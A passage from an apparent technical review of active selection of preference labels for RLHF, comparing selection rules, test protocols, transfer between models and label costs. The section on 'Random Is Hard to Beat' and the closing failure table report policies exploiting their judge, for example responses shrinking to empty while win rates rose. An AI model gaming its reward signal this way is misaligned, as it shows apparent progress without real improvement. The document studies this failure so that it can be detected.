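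A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro supplied the labels, in batches of 32. The test measured how often the highest-scoring of 100 new responses beat a single response from Gemini Nano, according to the same reward model. Over five runs, double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match what passive sampling achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, probably because it kept comparing poor responses.

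The ensemble predicted individual labels no better than a single network did, but it was much better at predicting pairs of labels jointly. Joint prediction requires modeling how the answer to one comparison should change the prediction for another, and selecting comparisons depends on this kind of uncertainty estimate.

All the methods eventually stopped improving. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's limited capacity, and they expect better performance from also training the underlying language model. The training procedure may have contributed to the plateau, since it kept only the latest 3,200 labels.

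Gemini Nano itself never changed, so the system could only choose among responses the model already tended to write. Liu, Chen and colleagues criticise this, and their method, SEA, combines Thompson sampling with continual training of the policy. It samples from an uncertainty-aware reward model and uses the policy to propose responses. They tested SEA on TL;DR with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and three training methods, including DPO. They used a preference model to supply the labels and evaluate the results.

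They report that SEA needed fewer labels than random pairs from the current policy to reach the same win rates. It also beat APL and XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss. They used their own versions of both baselines, which updated the policy continually. This makes the comparison fairer, since APL originally worked in a few large rounds.

### Updating the reward model and the policy together

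Several members of the 2024 group at Google DeepMind studied the problem again with a larger model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy on up to 200,000 prompts, updating both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. The reward model starts from the same network as the policy, and they train its lower layers along with its head.

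The uncertainty estimate comes from 100 small heads added to the reward model's last layer. Each head consists of a fixed random network and a second network trained on the labels. Where there are few labels, the second network has not learned to correct for the first, so the heads disagree. The layers below are frozen while the heads train, so training the heads does not alter the features.

For each prompt, the policy generates sixteen responses, and the rule picks the pair whose win probability varies most across the heads. In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The rule pairs "positive" with "Neutral", while the pair with the lowest variance is "Positive" and "Positive sentiment". The rule chooses only which responses to compare, and every prompt gets a label.

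This rule is infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. Asghari and colleagues do not repeat that comparison. The change may have occurred because an improving policy produces fewer poor responses, so infomax wastes fewer labels on them.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the labels. Asghari and colleagues compared four procedures:

| Procedure | Who writes the responses | How it chooses the pair |
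| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline RLHF | the starting model | at random |
| Periodic RLHF | the policy, renewed every 25,600 labels | at random |
| Online RLHF | the policy, updated every 64 labels | at random |
| Information-directed exploration | the policy, updated every 64 labels | by the variance across the heads |

Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline RLHF with 200,000. This tenfold reduction reflects fresh responses and continual updates as well as the selection rule. Only the comparison with online RLHF isolates the effect of the selection rule. Asghari and colleagues plot a large improvement in that comparison but don't state how many fewer labels were needed.

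They also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion with offline RLHF. To make this projection, they fit a two-parameter curve to each procedure and extend the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they used. A small error in the slope would greatly change the projection.

With continual updates, the policy's performance eventually collapsed. The usual training signal for a response is its predicted probability of winning minus ½. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the collapse, and worked better than lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy. If training is unstable, a selection rule could appear to fail for reasons unrelated to the comparisons it chose.

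### How much of this still uses frozen features

| Work | Source of the uncertainty estimate | What the labels train |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | ten small networks on frozen embeddings | only the small networks |
| Ji and colleagues, theory | width on fixed features | a linear head and a policy over given responses |
| Kveton and colleagues | linear model on the policy's last layer | the policy |
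| Asghari and colleagues | 100 small heads on changing embeddings | the reward model and the policy |
| Lin and colleagues | width from the policy's gradients | the policy |
| Muldrew and colleagues | entropy and DPO margin | the policy |
| Ji and colleagues, experiment | DPO margin | the policy |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | random draws from a separate reward model | the reward model and the policy |

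The two Google DeepMind papers report the largest savings in labels, and both measure uncertainty with small networks on a language model's last layer. Only the earlier paper keeps the language model frozen throughout. The later one supports the narrower claim that a small uncertainty model is useful even when the language model's features change during training. Both papers use simulated labels, so the savings may differ in size with human labellers.

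Asghari and colleagues also report that replacing the linear head with a small network did not improve the procedures that choose pairs at random. Apparently, when the layers below the head are also being trained, they can supply whatever nonlinearity the reward needs. With frozen embeddings, the head has to supply it, so this result does not show that a linear head is enough in that case.

A separate reward model also seems worth keeping. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy without one, as DPO does, and could not match their online procedure. This weakens Lin and colleagues' objection that selection should use the policy's own implicit reward. However, the evidence comes from one group's own implementations, and they do not list ActiveDPO among the methods they tested.

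None of these papers compares a frozen encoder with an updated one while holding the selection rule, the responses and the training method fixed. Before paying for any extra labels, a labelling team can check whether updating the encoder matters for its own project. It can rank the same 5,000 candidate comparisons with the frozen encoder and with embeddings recomputed from the current policy, then count how many appear in the top 500 of both rankings. Unrelated rankings would share about 50. If the two share 400 or more, updating the encoder would change few of the comparisons the team pays to label.

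## Testing whether active selection beats random sampling

Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, list more than a decade of work in which active learning often failed to beat random sampling on language tasks. A labelling team therefore needs to test active selection against random sampling, keeping everything the same except how the comparisons are chosen.

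### A protocol

1. Draw a test set at random from the pool, label it and set it aside before any selection starts.
2. Give both methods the rest of the pool, with the same prompts and responses, and the same random first batch of labels.
3. Buy the same number of labels with each method and train the same model on them, tuning settings such as the penalty λ separately for each.
4. Repeat the whole process with different random seeds.
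5. Plot the results against the number of labels, up to a budget chosen in advance.
6. Train a policy on each set of labels, and have a judge that did not supply the labels compare the policies' responses.
7. Measure each policy's general ability before and after training.

If the policy writes its own candidate responses, the pools for active and random selection start to differ after the first update. The test can then match the two methods only on the prompts, the starting model and the number of responses per prompt.

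The test set has to be a random sample of the pool because actively chosen comparisons are unlike the rest of the pool, so accuracy on them does not predict accuracy on the pool. It also has to be fairly large. With 2,000 test comparisons and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 1.0 point. The difference between two models tested on separate sets of that size would have a standard error of 1.4 points. If both models are tested on the same set and disagree on 10% of it, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.7 points. Mistakes in the test labels also shrink the measured gain. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a true gain of 4 points looks like 2.

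If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 1-point gain at two standard errors takes 32 runs per method. With three runs, only gains above 3.3 points are detectable. Margatina and Aletras calculate that even a modest study, with five selection rules, ten rounds, five seeds and five datasets, has to train 1,250 models. Researchers therefore rarely tune each model, although a different setting might reverse the ranking of two rules. Fitting 1,250 small models on frozen embeddings would take under three hours at the speed Sun and colleagues reported.

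A learning curve shows how much accuracy a selection rule gains at each budget and how many labels it saves at each accuracy. A single point on the curve can mislead because curves cross, as when D-optimal design did well early in Zhao and Jun's experiment and then fell behind. Zhou and Biyik compute the area under each curve, then resample the runs to test whether the active version's area is reliably larger than the random version's. It was reliably larger for three of their five methods, including the ensemble, but not for dropout or their own PreferenceEKF, which only matched its random version.

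Percentages also need a clear denominator. Zhao and Jun take the difference in reward between their rule's chosen responses and a baseline's, and divide it by the baseline's gain over picking a response at random. A difference of 0.02 is therefore a 10% improvement if the baseline gains 0.20, but a 100% improvement if the baseline gains only 0.02.

Reward accuracy cannot be used to measure policy quality. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing response pairs. The method that always pairs an answer from a small Qwen model with an answer from a large one produced the best policy and the worst reward model.

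A live project usually has money for only one run. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, object that a team can check whether active selection worked only by collecting a large random sample, which defeats the purpose. But the team can also train on the random labels, which makes this less of a problem. If a selection rule saves 25% of labels, 1,000 random labels are as useful as 750 chosen ones, so the team loses the equivalent of 250 chosen labels. A more serious problem is that active selection's early lead over random sampling may not last, as Lowell and colleagues also found.

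### Labels from models and labels from people

Most studies replace human labellers with a reward model or a language model. If this model always picks the response it scores higher, its labels contain no noise relative to its scores, even on near ties. This greatly favours selection rules that target close comparisons.

Suppose a linear head has two weights and we want to find the direction of the true weight vector, which could be anywhere on a circle. If the labeller is perfectly consistent, each comparison that splits the remaining directions evenly rules out half of them, so eleven labels narrow 360° to 0.18°. Comparisons in random directions take about 2,000 labels to get equally close on average.

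Under the Bradley–Terry model, almost all of this advantage disappears, because the comparisons that split the remaining directions are near ties, which people answer almost at random. If the true weight vector and all the difference vectors have length 1, the best comparison gives about 2.1 times as much information about the direction as a random one. Selection then roughly halves the number of labels needed, whereas assuming a consistent labeller suggested a reduction of nearly 200 times.

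In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a language model rates each response separately and the one with the higher average rating wins, so the preferences can never form a cycle, although people's sometimes do. Researchers can make simulated labels more realistic by drawing each winner with its Bradley–Terry probability and answering at random 10% of the time. Running a test with and without this added randomness would show how much of a selection rule's gain depends on consistent labels.

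A few of the studies discussed so far used judgements from people:

| Study | Human judgements |
| --- | --- |
| Melo and colleagues | TL;DR summaries and news summaries |
| Zhao and Jun | Anthropic-HH |
| Liu, Shi and Sun | PRISM |
| Das and colleagues, dialogue experiment | Anthropic-HH, without choices that a reward model strongly disagreed with |
| Zhou and Biyik, separate test | crowdworkers' labels for control tasks |

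The two Google DeepMind papers found tenfold savings with simulated labels, but no study has matched this with human labels. The closest result is the 33% that Melo and colleagues saved on TL;DR.

Melo and colleagues, Zhao and Jun, and Liu and colleagues replayed recorded labels, hiding the answers in an existing dataset and revealing each one when a selection rule picked that comparison. The labelling mistakes are real, but the same mistakes appear in every run. Zhao and Jun point out that their 50 runs differ only in how the data was split, so the spread between runs does not show how much the result would change with different labellers.

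A replay also assumes that every label takes the same amount of time, although actively selected comparisons may take longer to judge. But Margatina and Aletras argue that tests on existing datasets may give a lower bound on how well active learning works with real data. A replay can therefore overstate or understate the benefit of active selection, and only a live test that records labeling time would show which.

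### *Random Is Hard to Beat*

*Random Is Hard to Beat* follows much of this protocol with recent models. It holds the prompts, starting models, generation and training budget constant, uses three seeds and checks general ability. It departs from the protocol mainly by using the same judge to supply the labels and measure the win rates.

The active rule follows Muldrew and colleagues: it chooses prompts with high entropy, then pairs with a large DPO margin. The policies were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each was first trained on the preferred responses in the dataset, then with DPO for 625 steps on pairs of its own responses. The three datasets had 10,000 examples each and covered harmlessness (Anthropic-HH), helpfulness (Anthropic-HH) and general instructions (UltraFeedback).

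The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to the GPT-5 family. Skywork is a stronger reward model, and Beaver is a reward model for safety. For the three smaller policies, this table gives the win rate against the starting model under active selection, minus the win rate under random sampling, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
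| Harmlessness | Beaver | +1.2 | +0.3 | +21.0 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | +22.8 | −1.2 | +18.5 |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | −4.4 | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | −7.0 | −18.7 | −3.4 |
| Helpfulness | DeBERTa | −4.6 | −1.3 | −11.3 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | −20.5 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | −36.8 | −11.2 | −15.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | +7.5 | +18.9 | +3.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B was trained only on UltraFeedback, and GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano compared the trained models with the starting model. With random sampling, the trained model won 54.7%, 58.1% and 53.4% of the time, respectively. With active selection, it won 49.0%, 51.6% and 49.1%, so it hardly improved on the starting model.

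The paper concludes that active selection offers little or no benefit, but its results are somewhat less favorable than that. Random sampling had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 settings, including all six with a GPT-5 judge.

Active selection led by 7.5 points or more in five settings, in each case because some policies collapsed under random sampling. These collapses lowered average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks by over 9 points in each setting. Where random sampling did not cause a collapse, active selection was never more than 2 points ahead.

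The paper suggests that active selection may reduce variance in settings where training is fragile. The clearest case is Gemma-2B on harmlessness with the Beaver judge, where benchmark accuracy changed by −9.55 ± 15.90 points under random sampling and by +0.06 ± 0.36 points under active selection (± is the standard deviation over three seeds).

However, the evidence for this is weak. The figures for random sampling could come from one run that lost about 28 points and two that barely changed. If one of the six runs was going to collapse regardless of the selection method, there was a 50% chance it would be a random-sampling run.

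The opposite happened with Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback and the DeBERTa judge, where accuracy changed by −9.42 ± 18.90 points under active selection and by +1.11 ± 0.57 under random sampling. Over all 27 settings, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points six times under random sampling and three times under active selection. If both methods were equally prone to such falls, at least six of the nine would still occur under random sampling about a quarter of the time.

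The collapses also show why win rates should be checked against general ability. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps, and by step 500 every sampled response was empty. The win rate still rose above 70%, presumably because an empty response cannot be harmful. Under random sampling with the DeBERTa judge, Qwen3-1.7B reached a 98% win rate on harmlessness while its benchmark accuracy fell by 5 points.

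Active selection also took about 20.2 times as long as random sampling. One cycle of choosing comparisons and updating the policy took 180.93 seconds with active selection and 8.95 seconds with random sampling.

### How far the result reaches

The paper tests only one selection rule, which had already done worse than random sampling with Llama-2 in experiments by Lin and colleagues. It does not test D-optimal design, confidence widths or any linear or kernel model on frozen embeddings. It also includes no models above 7 billion parameters and no human labels.

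Zhao and Jun's experiment on human preferences is more relevant to a linear head on frozen embeddings. In that experiment, their greedy rule beat random sampling. They did not train a policy, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* covers more rules. Thirty open models wrote responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model estimated their rewards and the uncertainty. Each rule chose one pair per prompt. Melikidze and colleagues then used each dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives improvements over the starting model. The policy score is the average over four benchmarks:

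| Rule | How it chooses the pair | Policy | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | at random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | the most uncertain pair | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | the favourites of two random reward draws | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | a strong response and its closest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | the favourite of one draw and the least favourite of another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
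| DeltaUCB | the pair with the highest optimistic chance of a clear winner | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | a small and a large Qwen model, with no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, infomax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB all produced worse policies than random sampling, while DRTS and DeltaUCB produced much better ones. With 5,000–10,000 comparisons, DRTS and DeltaUCB produced better policies than random sampling did with 60,000. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 actively selected comparisons to match training on the full original dataset.

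Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to DPO learning more from pairing a clearly better response with a clearly worse one than from pairing two good ones. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good responses but compared them with each other.

This supports choosing pairs with a large gap in quality more than it supports using uncertainty. DeltaQwen has no uncertainty estimate and needs no labels, yet it gave the best policy. A test of DRTS or DeltaUCB should therefore compare them with a simple rule that produces large gaps, as well as with random sampling. The ranking also depends on the policy's training method. With IPO or SimPO in place of DPO, DeltaQwen did much worse, and random sampling did well when it had enough data.

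### Whether comparisons chosen for one model help another

Labels often remain in use after the model that selected them has been replaced. A team that selects comparisons with a linear head and later fine-tunes a full reward model on them also relies on those comparisons being useful to the second model.

Lowell and colleagues compared active selection with random sampling on text classification, using a support vector machine and two kinds of neural network on four datasets and averaging over ten runs. Active selection beat random sampling in 60.9% of cases when the same model selected the examples and trained on them, but in only 37.5% when one model trained on examples selected by another.

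One dataset's task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. With labels for 20% of the pool, a recurrent network reached 86.7% accuracy when trained on random examples and 87.6% on examples it had selected, but only 85.8% on examples selected by a convolutional network. For finding names in text, active selection consistently beat random sampling, whether or not the model that selected the examples was the one trained on them.

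The choice of embedding also mattered. Lowell and colleagues could not reproduce an earlier study's results, and they traced much of the discrepancy to having used different word embeddings. A selection rule that works with one frozen encoder may therefore not work with another.

Pretrained models seem to share data more easily. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on texts that one of the other two had chosen. They used four datasets and up to 1,500 labels, with 20 different starting sets for each of 72 combinations. These are the results against random sampling, measured by the area under the learning curve:

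| Selection rule | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy, which picks the least certain predictions | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| Core-set, which covers the model's embedding space | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| BADGE, which combines uncertainty and diversity | 20 | 2 | 2 |

The risk of doing worse than random sampling was greatest early on. When Jelenić and colleagues left out the first 500 labels, only 5 of the 72 combinations did worse. They also found that data transferred better when the two models would have chosen similar texts in a similar order, although the correlation was weak. How similar the choices were depended more on the selection rule than on the pair of models.

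Entropy tends to pick groups of similar texts, and different models start with different groups. Core-set's choices differed most between models, probably because each model has its own embedding space. Rules that use only the width under V may have the same weakness, since they also depend entirely on one embedding. D-optimal design with p(1 − p) is closer to BADGE because it uses both the prediction and the coverage, but none of these experiments tested it.

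*ActiveUltraFeedback* also tests transfer, using preference data. An ensemble on a frozen model chose the pairs, and other models trained on them. Two selection rules transferred well to both the policy and the reward model, so selection on frozen embeddings can help a separately trained model. The experiment does not show how much performance was lost in the transfer, because no model trained on pairs it had chosen itself.

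A team can use its control sample to test whether chosen comparisons that help the linear head also help the final model. It trains the final model once on 1,000 chosen comparisons and once on 1,000 random ones, then compares the two models on the random test set. If the chosen comparisons help only the linear head, the team should buy its remaining labels for randomly selected comparisons.

### When selection pays for itself

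Active selection saves money if

label price × labels saved > cost of selection + cost of delay

The labels saved are the horizontal gap between the two learning curves at the accuracy the team needs. The figures in this example are all assumptions:

| Assumed figure | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Labels needed with random sampling | 10,000 |
| Labels needed with active selection | 7,500 |
| Price per label | $1 |
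| Computing for selection | $50 |
| Staff time to build and check the rule | $2,000 |
| Cost of waiting for labels between batches | $1,000 |

Selection saves $2,500 in labels but costs $3,050, so the team loses $550. It would break even if each label cost $1.22. With expert labels at $5 each, the team would gain $9,450.

The break-even price is sensitive to how long the chosen comparisons take. If they cost 20% more each because they are harder to judge, 7,500 of them cost as much as 9,000 random ones, and the break-even price rises to $3.05. Preparing the list of queries in advance, as in the practical version of APO, removes the waiting cost and lowers the original break-even price to $0.82. A second project that reuses the same code would have little staff cost and could break even at a much lower price.

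With AI labels at less than a cent each, the 2,500 labels saved are worth under $25, which does not even cover the computing.

By the same calculation, the 20-fold slowdown in *Random Is Hard to Beat* costs little compared with the labels. Labelling 10,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes about 156 cycles, so an extra 172 seconds per cycle adds about 7.5 hours. At an assumed $4 an hour for the graphics processor, that is $30, the price of 30 human labels at $1 each. The paper's main evidence against the rule is therefore that it saved no labels. The rule's running time would matter only if labels were nearly free.

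### Common failures and what to do about them

Selection rules often choose outliers first. Margatina and Aletras describe a study of questions about images in which none of eight active learning rules beat random sampling. The rules kept choosing groups of similar examples that were unlike the rest of the data. In another study, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, uncertainty-based rules matched or beat random sampling once the researchers removed the hardest-to-learn examples.

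Selecting by confidence width can have the same problem, because at first it picks the comparisons with the longest difference vectors. If a garbled response makes a difference vector three times the usual length, that comparison is ranked first. Someone has to read the unusual comparisons before removing any, because some come from rare prompts that random sampling misses and should be kept.

No selection rule can make up for an embedding that doesn't encode the quality people care about. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their D-optimal rules depend on informative embeddings.

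| Failure | Symptoms | Remedies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outliers chosen first | The first batch contains many garbled or off-topic responses, and test accuracy hardly rises | Read the first 50 choices, remove broken responses from the pool, and limit the length of z |
| Near-duplicate batches | A batch covers few distinct prompts, and smaller batches do much better | Update the widths after every pick, and limit the number of comparisons per prompt |
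| Noisy near ties | Several people judging the same chosen comparisons often disagree, and more labels do not improve accuracy | Stop asking once the whole interval lies close to zero, and favour moderate reward differences |
| Features that miss the relevant quality | Widths shrink while test accuracy stays flat, and a fine-tuned model does better on the same labels | Try another layer or encoder, or fine-tune the encoder, and sample at random in the meantime |
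| Data that suit only the model that chose them | Chosen comparisons help the linear head but not the final model | Use a rule that combines uncertainty with diversity, and add random comparisons |
| A policy that exploits its judge | The win rate rises while responses become shorter or benchmark accuracy falls | Read samples during training, use a separate judge for the final test, and run more seeds |
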